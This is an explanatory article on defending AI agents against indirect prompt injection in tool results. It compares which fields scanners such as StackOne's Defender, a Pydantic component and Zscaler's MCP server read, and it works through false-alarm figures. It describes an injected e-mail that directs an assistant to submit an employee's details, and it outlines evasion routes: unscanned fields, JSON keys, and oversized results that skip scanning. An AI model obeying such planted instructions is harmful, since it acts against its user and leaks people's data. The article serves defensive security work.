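# Which fields of a tool result to scan for prompt injection, and what is missed when some are skipped

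## What is inspected when an agent's tool returns data?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by taking actions as well as writing text. It acts through tools, which are functions that do things such as search a mailbox, look up a calendar or query a database. At each step, the model writes either its final answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments. The software around the model runs the call and adds the data the tool returns, called the tool result, to the model's input. The model then chooses its next step. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how many appointments there are today. The model first calls a tool with the date as its argument.

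Much of the data a tool returns is written by people the user doesn't know. Anyone can send an e-mail or open a support ticket, and the agent will read it. Language models have no built-in division between instructions and data, so a sentence in an e-mail can affect the model much as a sentence from the user does. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in the data so that the agent acts against its user's wishes.

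Yu and colleagues describe an agent's normal run as a chain in which the model issues a call C₁, the tool returns an observation O₁, the model issues C₂ based on O₁, and so on until the final answer. An attacker has to alter only one observation to make the next call serve the attacker's goal. Because every later step takes the whole history as input, the damage can carry through to the end. Defences therefore usually sit between the tool and the model, where a module P processes every result so that the model receives P(O) instead of O.

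The planted text need not look like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early attacks could be as crude as a direct order to AI agents in a Wikipedia article, but that effective ones now resemble the social engineering used on people. It reproduces a 2025 e-mail that outside researchers reported to OpenAI. The body reads like a friendly follow-up about a restructuring, but partway through is a statement telling the recipient's assistant that it is authorized to look up an employee's details and submit them to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time with one particular user request.

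### A tool result and its fields

Tools usually return JSON, a text format for structured data. A JSON object is a set of pairs, each with a key (a name) and a value. The value can be a string (text), a number, a boolean (true or false), null, an array (a list), or another object. Because objects can be nested, a path identifies each field. For example, `user.login` is the `login` value inside the `user` object.

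The result below is an invented, much simplified example of what a code-hosting service might return when an agent asks about a pull request, which is a programmer's proposal to merge changes into a project.

```json
{
  "id": 48213,
  "state": "open",
  "draft": false,
  "created_at": "2026-10-02T09:14:00Z",
  "title": "Fix rounding in invoice totals",
  "body": "Discounted invoices were off by a cent. This rounds once, at the end.",
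  "user": { "login": "mara-lind" },
  "head": {
    "ref": "fix-invoice-rounding",
    "repo": { "html_url": "https://git.example/mara-lind/billing" }
  },
  "labels": [ { "name": "bug" }, { "name": "billing" } ],
  "commits": [
    { "message": "Round the invoice total once" },
    { "message": "Add a test for discounted invoices" }
  ],
  "additions": 31,
  "diffstat": { "src/invoice.py": 12, "tests/test_invoice.py": 19 },
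  "avatar": "iVBORw0KGgoAAAANSUhEUgAA..."
}
```

This result has 14 fields if `labels[].name` and `commits[].message` count once each. The square brackets stand for every item in a list, so one field can occur many times. Nine fields hold ordinary strings: `state`, `created_at`, `title`, `body`, `user.login`, `head.ref` (the name of the branch with the changes), `head.repo.html_url`, `labels[].name` and `commits[].message`. Of these, only the title, the body and the commit messages are plainly free text, meant for prose that a person writes. The `id` and `additions` fields are numbers, and `draft` is a boolean.

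The last two fields are odder. `avatar` is a JSON string, but its characters encode a picture (cut short above). `diffstat` maps file paths to line counts, so its text is in the keys and its values are only numbers. Software that scans only the values would find 12 and 19 there and miss the file names.

### From the tool to the model

Between the call and the model's next step, four things happen:

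1. The tool returns its data.
2. A scanner, if the developer has installed one, reads some or all of that data and looks for injected instructions.
3. The agent's software turns the result into text. For a JSON result this often means writing out the whole object as one long string, keys and punctuation included.
4. The model reads that text, together with the user's request and the earlier steps.

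StackOne, a vendor of tools for agents, documents a scanner that runs on each tool response before the model receives it. The scanner attaches a report to the data with a risk level, a list of the fields it sanitized, and the suspicious patterns it found, sorted by field. Blocking high-risk results is a separate setting, and when it is off, a result rated high-risk can still reach the model.

Steps 2 and 4 need not cover the same text. Many scanners use field scoping, reading only some fields of a result, by rules that differ between products. Suppose a scanner reads only `title`, `body` and `commits[].message` in the pull request above. If it finds nothing in those three fields, the agent's software serializes the object as usual and the model reads all 14. Yu and colleagues make a related complaint about detectors in general, which is that once a result passes, the entire content goes to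 the agent.

They also observe that tools often return far more data than the task requires, and that injections are often in the unneeded part. An agent sending an e-mail needs only one address, but the contact lookup may also return a phone number, a postal address, a description and some comments, all of which enter the model's context. A developer who considers only the fields the agent uses will therefore underestimate how much text reaches the model.

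Field scoping can still be reasonable, since nobody can write a sentence into a field that can hold only true or false. Whether the other 11 fields matter depends on who can write to them and how much text of the writer's choosing each can carry. We can't infer either from knowing that a field isn't meant for prose.

### Pattern matching and classifiers

Scanners judge the text they read in two main ways. One is pattern matching, which applies fixed rules, commonly regular expressions (a notation for describing strings), to find phrases and markers known from earlier attacks. A rule might look for a request to disregard previous instructions, or for the kind of label that separates system messages from user messages in a chat. Such rules take little compute, and a developer can see exactly which rule fired on which field. However, Yu and colleagues point out that they fail on new patterns,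 and they would find little to match in the restructuring e-mail, which is mostly ordinary office prose.

A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be an injection, and the scanner flags any text that scores at or above a chosen threshold. Yu and colleagues used a classifier from the company ProtectAI as a baseline. It builds on DeBERTa, a language model small enough to run beside the agent's own. A classifier can catch wording that no rule anticipates, but it uses computing time on every call and needs retraining as attackers change their methods. Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless text. OpenAI reports that systems which sort inputs into malicious and regular do not usually catch fully developed attacks, and compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It gives no detection rates, so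 the claim rests on the experience of one well-placed company. The claim also concerns only text that the classifier has read, and even a very good classifier will miss an injection in a field that the scanner skips.

### What a Model Context Protocol result contains

In practice, the JSON object that we have so far called "the whole result" arrives inside a wrapper. For a large share of agents, the wrapper follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools. In MCP, a server offers the tools, and a client, part of the software around the model, calls them and passes on the results. The current version of the specification is dated 28 July 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

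Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) puts a tool result's main data in two fields, `content` and `structuredContent`. `content` is a list of items, which can be text, images, audio, links to resources such as files, or embedded resources with their own text. `structuredContent` can hold any JSON value, including a bare string or a list, so a scanner cannot count on finding named fields at the top level. Servers that fill `structuredContent` are advised but not required to repeat the same JSON as text in `content` for older clients.

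Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) reserves the `_meta` field for additional metadata, such as identifiers for tracing a request or the server's name and version. The server reports its own name and the protocol does not verify it, so the specification warns against using it for security decisions. Choosing which fields to scan based on that name would be such a decision.

Errors take two forms. If the tool runs into a problem, such as being given a date in the past, the server returns a normal result with the explanation in `content` and `isError` set to true. If the request itself is faulty, the server returns a protocol error with a numeric code, a message and optional data of any type.

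| Part | What it holds | Does the model normally receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| `content` | Text, images, audio, links, embedded resources | Usually, though some clients drop its text when `structuredContent` is present |
| `structuredContent` | Any JSON value | Depends on the client |
| `_meta` | Metadata for client and server | Normally not |
| Tool error (`isError`) | An explanation, inside `content` | Clients should pass it on, so that the model can correct itself |
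| Protocol error | Code, message, optional data | Clients may pass it on |

The specification also calls for servers to sanitize tool outputs and for clients to validate results before passing them to the model. It does not cover how to look for injected instructions or which parts of a result to check.

### Which parts clients pass on

Published guidance conflicts on whether the model sees `structuredContent`. OpenAI's developer documentation describes `structuredContent` and `content` as data that the model can inspect, and `_meta` as hidden from the model. The Agentic AI Foundation, writing about MCP Apps (small interfaces that a server displays inside the chat window), agrees about `_meta` but states that the model does not see `structuredContent` when `content` is also present.

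Clients differ in which fields of a tool result they send to the model. *Structured Content vs Content* (2026, last updated in June) surveys the source code of 18 open-source projects, counted as 19 clients because one project has two versions that behave differently. Ten clients send only `content`, including Google's gemini-cli and the code editor Zed. Four, including OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's VS Code, prefer `structuredContent` and drop the text. Another four send both, so the model may read the same data twice. The last sends both when both are present, and only `structuredContent` when `content` is empty. Some projects also vary internally. Goose, for example, sends `content` in conversation but prefers `structuredContent` when the agent works by writing code. A client that serializes the entire result may well include `_meta` in the model's input too, regardless of convention.

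The survey leaves out closed-source products, but a bug report covers some of them. In *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, Beno (2026) tested Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, by placing a different random marker in each part of a tool result and asking the model which markers it could see. Over five runs and three models, the model repeated the marker from `content` whenever there was one and never the marker from `structuredContent`. A reply in the same thread, apparently from Cursor's staff, confirmed the finding, which the test alone could not do because a model might fail to mention something it had received. In Claude Code, the Claude desktop app and the ChatGPT desktop app, the same test showed a preference for `structuredContent` over `content`.

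A scanner that reads only `content` can therefore miss what the model receives. Suppose a server puts "Pull request 48213 is open" in `content` and the 14 fields in `structuredContent`. The scanner checks one harmless sentence, which is enough in Cursor because the model receives the same sentence. A client that prefers `structuredContent` would instead give the model the 14 unscanned fields and leave out the sentence. A developer could build such a scanner without meaning to, because according to Beno, Cursor's hook for running custom code after an MCP call exposes only `content` and `isError`. Beno also reports that in May 2026 MCP's maintainers deferred a proposal to clarify the matter, so the specification seems unlikely to include a rule before the March release.

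One could avoid the mismatch by scanning the exact text that the client is about to give the model, but that text may no longer have separate fields. *Structured Content vs Content* covers 22 popular open-source servers, and only three of them send `structuredContent`. The servers were chosen to show different approaches, so the counts are not market shares. Eight write their JSON into a single block of text, as GitHub's server does, and a ninth does the same after discarding the schema its developers wrote. A pull request from GitHub's MCP server therefore arrives as one long string, and a scanner that wants `title` and `body` has to parse it back into JSON first. The other ten send text that is mostly prose, Markdown or some other rendering, where a JSON path such as `user.login` no longer points to anything, so a scanner generally has to read the whole block or use a separate parser for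 each server's layout.

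## How does a scanner choose which fields to read?

A scanner that uses field scoping has to pick its fields before it checks them for attacks. It can choose by the key's name, the tool that returned the result, what the value looks like, or the size of the whole result. Defender, the StackOne scanner mentioned above, uses all four, and its documentation is detailed enough to work out what it does with each field of a given result.

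StackOne publishes Defender as open-source packages for JavaScript and Python, and also runs it as a hosted service on the results that pass through StackOne's platform. The defaults differ between the packages and the service, and several have changed during 2026, so you can't tell which fields a team scans just from knowing that it uses Defender.

Defender has two main stages, which StackOne calls tiers. Tier 1 uses pattern matching and Tier 2 uses a classifier. Each tier has its own rule for choosing fields, and the two rules are easy to confuse.

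### Choosing by key name

Tier 1 reads a string only if its key is on a list of keys that StackOne considers risky. The README for version 0.7.1 of the Python package gives twelve defaults: `name`, `description`, `content`, `title`, `notes`, `summary`, `bio`, `body`, `text`, `message`, `comment` and `subject`. Keys with certain endings, such as `_body` and `_description`, also count, so Tier 1 would read a string under `issue_body`. Tier 1 ignores the contents of structural keys like `id`, `url` and `created_at`, which are not on the list.

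Tier 1 edits the text it reads as well as flagging it. It converts look-alike characters to plain ones, such as a Cyrillic "а" to the Latin letter, strips labels that imitate system or assistant messages, and removes phrases known from earlier attacks. It also checks for text hidden in an encoding such as Base64, which represents arbitrary data as letters and digits. A developer who passes on the package's output therefore gives the model the edited version.

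A key list has the advantage that anyone with the tool's schema can work out in advance what the scanner will read. But the list is a guess about how programmers at other companies name fields. If a help desk stores customers' complaints under `reason` or `details`, none of the twelve names would match. The endings that StackOne prints begin with an underscore, so on their own they wouldn't match camelCase keys such as `issueBody`, which are also common. Developers can add their own names and endings, but they first have to notice which ones are missing.

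### Choosing by tool

Defender has separate lists for several families of tools. When a tool's name matches one of the patterns below (the asterisk stands for any ending), Tier 1 uses that family's list instead of the default one.

| Tool names | Kind of system | Keys that Tier 1 reads |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail_*`, `email_*` | E-mail | `subject`, `body`, `snippet`, `content` |
| `documents_*` | Documents | `name`, `description`, `content`, `title` |
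| `github_*` | Code hosting | `name`, `title`, `body`, `description`, `message` |
| `hris_*` | Staff records | `name`, `notes`, `bio`, `description` |
| `ats_*` | Job applications | `name`, `notes`, `description`, `summary` |
| `crm_*` | Customer records | `name`, `description`, `notes`, `content` |

Each of these lists is shorter than the default and leaves out names that the default includes. The e-mail list has no `name`, so Tier 1 would skip a sender's display name or an attachment's file name stored under that key, although it would read the same key in a result from an unfamiliar tool. The list for customer records lacks `subject` and `body`, where a system might well store logged e-mails. The GitHub list lacks `comment`, `content` and `text`. A special list for a tool can therefore lower coverage, which developers probably don't expect from integrations that a vendor supports by name.

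The fields Defender reads also depend on the tool's name, which the developer's code passes in with the result. If the pull request comes from a tool named `get_pull_request`, without the `github_` prefix, Defender uses its default list. MCP stores the text of a text item under the key `text`, so a developer who passes Defender a raw MCP result under a `github_` name might get no pattern matching at all, unless the library unwraps the result first. The README doesn't cover that case.

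Lists can also lag behind the data. In March 2026, StackOne's README on GitHub listed `name`, `title`, `body` and `description` for `github_*` tools, but not `message`, the key that holds the free-text commit messages in our example. The README for version 0.4.5 of the JavaScript package, which Pkg Stats' *@stackone/defender* reproduces, listed the same four keys. For the Python package, StackOne left `message` out of the README for version 0.1.1 and added it in the next release, 0.1.2.

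The README edit may mean that Defender started matching patterns in commit messages, or only that StackOne corrected an outdated table. If the old table was accurate, the effect depended on the edition. The March JavaScript README lists the classifier as on by default and applied to all fields, so it would have covered commit messages anyway. The Python README for 0.1.1 lists the classifier as off by default, so a developer who kept that version's default settings would have had no scanning of commit messages. The documentation for version 0.1.2 lists both tiers as on.

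Some products choose by tool and inspect either the whole result or none of it. Cisco's *Sensitive tools* describes a settings file for DefenseClaw, Cisco's security software for agents, in which the developer must list a tool by its exact name for its results to be inspected. The file governs a search for personal data, not injections, but any scanner with the same design would stop inspecting a tool's results as soon as someone renamed the tool.

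Developers can also use StackOne's kit to turn Defender off for a group of tools. *Tool Defense* recommends this for trusted internal flows where the developer has already vetted the source of the data. But whether a flow is internal is a poor guide to whether its text can be trusted, because much of the text in a company's internal customer database comes from customers.

### What the classifier reads

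Tier 2 is MiniLM, a small language model of about 22 MB that StackOne has trained further to recognise injections. Defender collects strings from the result, splits them into sentences, and groups the sentences into chunks small enough for the model, which gives each chunk a score between 0 and 1. StackOne's *Defender*, the documentation of the hosted service, lists default thresholds of 0.5 for medium risk and 0.8 for high risk. The open-source model now uses two scores. According to StackOne's *The Leading Prompt Injection Defense*, it blocks text only if the score for resembling an injection is at least 0.50 and the score for resembling an ordinary instruction to a person is below 0.64.

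By default, the package gives the classifier every string in the result, whatever its key. This covers many more fields than Tier 1 does. For example, the classifier scores a branch name under `head.ref` or an address under `html_url`, even though neither key is on any key list.

Developers can limit the classifier to chosen keys with a setting called `tier2_fields`. The README's example is `subject`, `body` and `snippet`, a sensible choice for e-mail. If a developer copied that line into an agent that also reads pull requests, the classifier would read only the body out of the 14 fields in our example. If a result has none of the chosen keys, the classifier has nothing to score. In the hosted service, the report attached to the result then gives a reason for skipping Tier 2, such as that Defender extracted no strings, but this only helps developers who read the report.

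StackOne's pages give conflicting accounts of when the Tier 2 classifier runs. *Tool Defense 101* says it runs only when Tier 1 has flagged something, and then scores only the risky fields that Tier 1 surfaced. The hosted service's documentation, including the latest version, says both tiers run in parallel on every response, so *Tool Defense 101* is probably out of date.

If the classifier ran only after Tier 1 flagged something, it could miss the cases that make it worth having. Text under an unlisted key would never reach it. The restructuring e-mail from the previous section probably wouldn't either, because it would match few patterns even though it is in a field that Tier 1 reads.

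### Choosing by the look of the value

A component called the Semantic Field Extractor can also reduce how much text the classifier reads. Dingeto, in *Detection Isn't the Hard Part*, a post on StackOne's blog, describes it as a very small model (about 0.7 MB) built with FastText, a library for fast text classification. It runs before the classifier and labels each string in the result either "pass", which sends the string on to be scored, or "drop", which leaves it out.

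The extractor chooses what to scan by the shape of each value, not by where it came from. It drops strings that look like UUIDs (long random identifiers), timestamps, version numbers, opaque tokens and other identifiers. These strings look unusual to a classifier trained on language, so it tends to score them erratically and raise false alarms. Skipping them also saves time. Because a UUID looks the same in every system, this method works on tools that StackOne has never seen, unlike a list of key names. Dingeto also assumes, without a test in the post, that such strings aren't realistic places for an injection.

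A dropped string disappears only from the copy that the classifier reads. According to the Python README, it stays in the result, and the model still receives it. The library also returns a list called `fields_dropped` with the path of every string it left out of classification. Tier 1 is unaffected because it works on the original result. The extractor may drop a value under `name` that looks like an identifier, but Tier 1's pattern matching still reads it.

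It is not clear whether the extractor drops URLs, which matters because an attacker can fit a good deal of text in one. The hosted service's documentation lists URLs among the values it skips, along with UUIDs and timestamps. Dingeto's list doesn't include them, and StackOne's product page mentions only IDs, hashes and enum codes (short fixed values such as `open` or `closed`). All three describe a trained model, which has no written rule for URLs and might well treat a short web address differently from a long one full of parameters. A developer can check by running typical results through the library with the extractor on and seeing which URLs appear in `fields_dropped`.

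The extractor is off by default in the packages and on by default in the hosted service. Using it in Python requires an extra installation. If the extractor can't load, every string goes to the classifier unfiltered, which increases coverage but takes more time and causes more false alarms. This is called "failing open", although the term usually means that a security control has stopped protecting anything.

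The hosted service has since added a third check, Deep Scan, in which a large language model reviews the response. The default mode, Light, doesn't use Deep Scan. Hybrid mode uses it only for responses that the first two checks rate as suspicious. A string that the extractor dropped can't affect the classifier's rating, so an injection in that string would normally not trigger a Deep Scan. Deep mode scans every response, but StackOne doesn't specify whether the reviewing model receives the dropped strings.

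### Choosing by size

In the hosted service, size limits override all the other rules. By default, Defender runs neither its patterns nor its classifier on a response larger than 1,048,576 bytes (1 MB) or longer than 10,000 words. A project's owner can choose to block these responses or scan them anyway, and can change both limits.

Ten thousand words of English take up roughly 60,000 bytes, a small fraction of the byte limit, so prose reaches the word limit first. Thirty e-mails of 350 words each would exceed the word limit, and so would one long report. An agent that summarises a busy mailbox could exceed it every day without being attacked.

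An attacker could also exceed the size limit on purpose. Because the limit applies to the whole result, someone who can write a very long text into any one field, even a harmless text, may be able to turn off scanning for every field, including the one that holds the injection. Skipping the scan is the choice that keeps an agent running smoothly, but it is also the worst available choice for security, and it seems an odd default for a product that otherwise runs on every response.

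The Python README lists no equivalent limit. It describes scoring in batches to keep memory use down on large results. The object Defender returns includes a value named `truncated_at_depth`, which suggests that Defender stops at some level of nesting, though the README gives no number.

### The pull request under three settings

Suppose a tool named `github_get_pull_request` returns the pull request from the previous section, and the developer uses the current Python package. The table shows which fields Defender would read with pattern matching alone, with the classifier added for all strings, and with the extractor placed in front of the classifier. Pattern matching runs in all three cases. The entries follow from StackOne's documentation, not from a test run, and "unclear" means the documentation isn't enough to tell.

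| Field | Patterns only | With classifier on all strings | With classifier behind the extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| `title` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `body` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `commits[].message` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `labels[].name` | Yes | Yes | Yes by patterns, unclear for the classifier |
| `user.login` | No | Yes | Unclear |
| `head.ref` | No | Yes | Unclear |
| `head.repo.html_url` | No | Yes | Unclear (StackOne's pages differ) |
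| `state` | No | Yes | Probably not |
| `created_at` | No | Yes | No |
| `avatar` | No | Yes, as characters and not as a picture | Probably not |
| `id`, `draft`, `additions` | No | No | No |
| `diffstat` | No | No | No |
| **Fields read, of 14** | **4** | **10** | **4 to 7** |

Pattern matching reads roughly what a person would pick out as text, plus the label names. With the GitHub list from the March README, it would have read three fields and missed the commit messages. The second setting reads all ten strings but skips the numbers, the boolean and `diffstat`, whose only text is in its keys.

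The range in the last column comes from the user name, the branch name and the URL. A branch name like `fix-invoice-rounding` is made of English words but looks like an identifier, and it is unclear from StackOne's descriptions whether the extractor would keep it. Because the extractor evaluates each value, it may keep a field in one pull request and drop the same field in the next. A developer using a key list can write down in advance which fields will go unread, but with the extractor this is known only after it has run.

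### The same library with other defaults

Many developers will use Defender through a framework that has already made some of these choices. Pydantic's *Prompt Injection Defender* documents a component that adds StackOne's Python package to agents built with Pydantic AI, a Python framework. By default, the component uses only pattern matching and lets every result through unchanged, though a developer can have it report what it finds. The classifier requires a separate installation and a setting called `semantic_detection`. Pydantic notes that on Python 3.15 the separate installation currently provides only pattern matching, because the software that runs the classifier isn't yet available for that version.

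With these defaults, the first column of the table applies to an agent that fetches our pull request. A developer who read about Defender's classifier and then installed the Pydantic component with its default settings would get only pattern matching on four fields, in report-only mode.

The component treats a result that is a single string as if it were the value of `content`, so pattern matching reads all of it. If a server sends the pull request as JSON written into one string, the patterns run over everything in it, including the branch name, the URL and the file names in `diffstat`. The component scans less of the same data when it arrives as a structured object, because the key list then applies.

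Pydantic is unusually open about what the component leaves out. The component never classifies text used as a key, even with `semantic_detection` on, so it misses the file names in a structured result's `diffstat`. It doesn't fetch or decode images, audio, video or documents. It doesn't check the messages a tool sends when it fails or asks for a retry, although models commonly receive those messages and an error can quote text from the data that caused it. It also doesn't check the results of tools that run on the model provider's side, such as hosted web search. This last gap is a big one for some agents, because strangers can easily put text on web pages.

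The component also runs as close to the tool as possible, before other parts of the agent reshape the result. The fields are still separate at that point, so the component can use a list of keys to choose which ones to read. However, a later step can change the data, so the model may not read the same text that the component approved.

### Cleaning every string

A scanner can also read every field. The security company Zscaler offers an MCP server that lets agents manage its products, and the server cleans every string in every tool result. According to Zscaler's *Output Sanitization*, it does this because administrators can edit fields such as rule descriptions, location names and labels, and Zscaler's systems return them exactly as typed. The server cleans nested objects and lists down to a depth of 32, with no list of risky keys and no exceptions for particular tools. Cleaning is on by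 default, and only an environment variable intended for diagnostics turns it off.

Each string goes through three steps:

1. The server removes invisible and control characters, such as zero-width spaces and the characters that reverse the direction of text.
2. It strips all HTML tags and comments. It also reduces a Markdown image to its caption, and rewrites a Markdown link so that the address appears as plain text.
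3. It looks at the labels on code blocks. A label that imitates a role or a command, such as "system" or "override", becomes "text", while the code itself stays as it was.

None of these steps checks what a sentence means. Zscaler says that a rule description containing a plain request to ignore previous instructions will get through, and regards that as a problem for the model to handle. So the server reads far more fields than Defender's Tier 1 but looks for much less in them. It would catch an instruction hidden in an HTML comment in any field, but it would leave the wording of the restructuring e-mail unchanged.

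Cleaning rules are practical to run over many fields because each rule has a narrow target. A rule that deletes zero-width spaces can run over timestamps and identifiers without raising false alarms, because those fields don't normally contain any. A classifier must score each of those strings, and some of the scores will be wrong. However, cleaning also strips the tags from fields that legitimately contain HTML.

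Even here, the server does not change keys. Zscaler reasons that keys are names fixed by a program, and that changing them would break any software that looks up values by key. This is reasonable for a key like `description`, but not for an object like `diffstat`, whose keys are file names chosen by a contributor. A Zscaler-style cleaner would return those names unchanged. Changing them might well break software, but a scanner could read them without breaking anything.

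## What does reading fewer fields save?

Skipping fields can reduce false alarms and computing time, and StackOne recommends its field filter to customers for both reasons. A false alarm is a harmless item that the scanner flags, and if blocking is on, the agent loses data it needed. Almost all public figures on field scoping come from StackOne. Independent researchers have also measured false alarms on tool results, but mostly with detectors that read the whole result.

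### Why harmless data looks like an attack

The harmless examples used to train prompt injection classifiers have often been ordinary prose, such as Wikipedia paragraphs, which differs from the text that business software produces. Dingeto lists three harmless strings that an early version of Defender's classifier flagged: `restrictAbsenceEdit`, a configuration field in the HR system Workday; "Bulk updated description", an entry in a log of customer records; and "Delete Test Field", a label that an administrator typed. All three read like commands, and the classifier's training data had included no harmless examples like them.

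UUIDs and other identifiers also get erratic scores, and even polite requests meant for people can look suspicious. In *Training a 22MB Prompt Injection Classifier*, Dingeto gives the example of a form that asks applicants to select their highest level of education.

Researchers call this tendency over-defence. *InjecGuard* (2024) attributes it to classifiers taking a shortcut and labelling text malicious because it contains a trigger word such as "ignore". The same paper introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain such words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite flagged 1.77% of the NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Two other models flagged none, so trigger words don't have to cause false alarms. These tests used prompts rather than tool results.

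### StackOne's test on 940 payloads

In a test reported by Dingeto, version 0.5.8 of Defender flagged about 7% of 940 harmless payloads from HR, recruiting and customer-record systems. Each payload is a whole tool result, so the rate is per result, not per field.

StackOne then retrained the classifier on harmless data that resembles attacks. The data included real tool results, automated e-mails, text in several languages, and the output of programming tools, where words like "kill" and "delete" are routine. The retrained version, 0.6.3, flagged about 1.7%. Adding the Semantic Field Extractor, which drops identifier-like strings before the classifier reads them, lowered the rate to about 0.2%. The extractor dropped about 45% of the fields.

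| Defender version | Results flagged | Blocked calls per 1,000 | Ten-call tasks with at least one blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5.8 | about 7% | 70 | 52% |
| 0.6.3, extractor off | about 1.7% | 17 | 16% |
| 0.6.3, extractor on | about 0.2% | 2 | 2% |

The flagging rates come from the vendor. The other columns are calculated from them, assuming that blocking is on and, for the last column, that each call has the same independent chance of being flagged. At a 7% flagging rate, an agent would lose at least one result in about half of its ten-call tasks, and few teams would leave blocking on for long.

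A rate of 0.2% on 940 payloads means about two false alarms, compared with about 16 when the extractor is off. The improvement is too large to be chance, but with only two cases the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.8%. The gain from retraining is harder to judge because StackOne drew some of its new training data from the same kinds of systems as the test, and Dingeto doesn't say whether the company kept the test payloads separate.

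StackOne also tested version 0.6.3, with the extractor on, using two public datasets that were not part of its training data. The false positive rate was about 0.9% on ToolACE, a set of business API responses, and about 0.1% on ChatML, a set of 10,000 conversation samples. The ToolACE rate is equivalent to about nine blocked calls per 1,000, more than four times the rate on StackOne's own payloads. Dingeto adds that the extractor made little difference to either rate. This is expected for conversations, which have few fields to drop. The ToolACE result suggests that the large benefit on StackOne's payloads may not carry over to other companies' tools.

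False-alarm rates also depend heavily on the test set. StackOne's undated *Benchmark Performance Comparison* lists 140 false alarms by Defender on 847 harmless prompts, or 16.5%. A StackOne product page updated in March 2026 gives 5.8% on public collections of prompts. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.2%.

All 940 payloads were harmless, so the test could measure only false positives, and a scanner that read nothing would have had a rate of 0%. Dingeto's post gives no recall for attacks placed in the fields that the extractor drops.

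### How false alarms add up across fields

Suppose a scanner flags a whole result whenever any one of its fields looks suspicious. Let f be the chance that it flags a given harmless field, and n the number of fields it reads. Each field passes with probability 1 − f. If the fields are independent, all n pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm in the result is therefore

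1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the scanner wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless fields (f = 0.5%), a result with 40 scanned fields has about an 18% chance of a false alarm, which means about 182 blocked calls per 1,000. To keep the rate per result at 1%, the scanner could flag only about one harmless field in 4,000.

Dropping 45% of the 40 fields leaves 22 and lowers the chance that a call is blocked to about 10%, or 104 calls per 1,000. This 43% reduction is close to the share of fields dropped, as expected if every field were equally likely to cause an alarm.

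StackOne measured a much larger reduction. Its false alarm rate fell from 1.7% to 0.2%, or by about 88%, although the extractor dropped only 45% of the fields. The dropped fields must therefore have caused most of the alarms. If they caused 88%, the average dropped field was about nine times as likely to cause one as the average kept field. Which fields a scanner skips therefore matters far more than how many it skips. A team that skipped a random 45% would lose nearly half its coverage and get only about half of StackOne's reduction in false alarms.

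The factor of nine is rough, partly because Defender doesn't follow the simple any-field rule. Dingeto describes a further step that lowers a result's score when only a few of its strings look suspicious. One suspicious string in 50 lowers the score a lot, while ten in 50 hardly change it. The reasoning is that real injections raise the scores of several strings, which seems doubtful for an attack like the restructuring e-mail, where everything is in one body. Dingeto writes that the step doesn't reduce recall on real attacks but gives no figures.

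Dropping identifiers could even improve detection slightly if the adjustment depends on the share of suspicious strings. Removing 23 identifiers changes that share from one in 50 to one in 27, so Defender would lower the score less.

### False alarms in independent tests

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on harmless tool results from two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant with access to e-mail, travel bookings, a bank account and a chat workspace. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task, with no language model and no attacks, and collected 339 results from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. The detectors were not restricted to particular fields of these results.

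The false positive rates per result ran from zero to over 90%. ProtectAI's second classifier flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business e-mails, but 30.1% of the AgentDojo results and 66.9% of the τ-bench results. A low false positive rate on prose therefore does not imply a low rate on structured data. PIGuard, a detector designed to reduce over-defence, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a result whose only text was a notice that a password had been updated. The notice was under the key `message`, which is on Defender's default key list, so scanning only the listed keys would not have prevented the false alarm.

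Liu also counted the tasks with at least one flagged result, so the formula can also be tested on whole tasks, with the results in a task treated like the fields in a result. AgentDojo has about 3.5 results per task and τ-bench has about 2.3.

| Detector and benchmark | Results flagged | Tasks affected, by the formula | Tasks affected, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1, AgentDojo | 3.5% | 12% | 12.4% |
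| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| PIGuard, τ-bench | 11.0% | 23% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 92% | 80.3% |

The formula's estimates are close in some rows and too pessimistic in others, most of all for Prompt Guard 1, a detector from Meta. This is probably because tasks differ in length and false alarms cluster, since a tool that triggers a detector once tends to do so every time. False alarms should cluster across fields too. If a list has 20 records with the same odd label, a classifier will probably flag all 20 or none. So the 18% in the earlier example is better read as a rough upper estimate.

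In the closest thing to an independent test of field scoping, Liu removed the keys from AgentDojo's results so that PIGuard read only the values. The false positive rate fell by about two thirds, from 20.0% to 6.7% of results, while recall barely changed (73.1% before, 74.3% after). But AgentDojo places its attacks in values, so the experiment could not measure how many attacks would be missed if they were planted in keys, such as the file names in our `diffstat`.

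Removing the keys also did little for PIGuard at a stricter setting. When Liu set the threshold so that only 1% of harmless results would trigger an alarm, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections when the keys were included and 3.0% when they were removed, so reading less text did not make it a suitable detector.

Some detectors had few false alarms to begin with. One from Horizon-Labs, trained on agent-style inputs, flagged none of the harmless AgentDojo results and 0.7% of those from τ-bench. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 82.2% of the injections on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench. Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models flagged at most 0.6% of harmless results. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of its input. Labelling the text as a tool result reduced its false alarm rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4% without skipping any fields.

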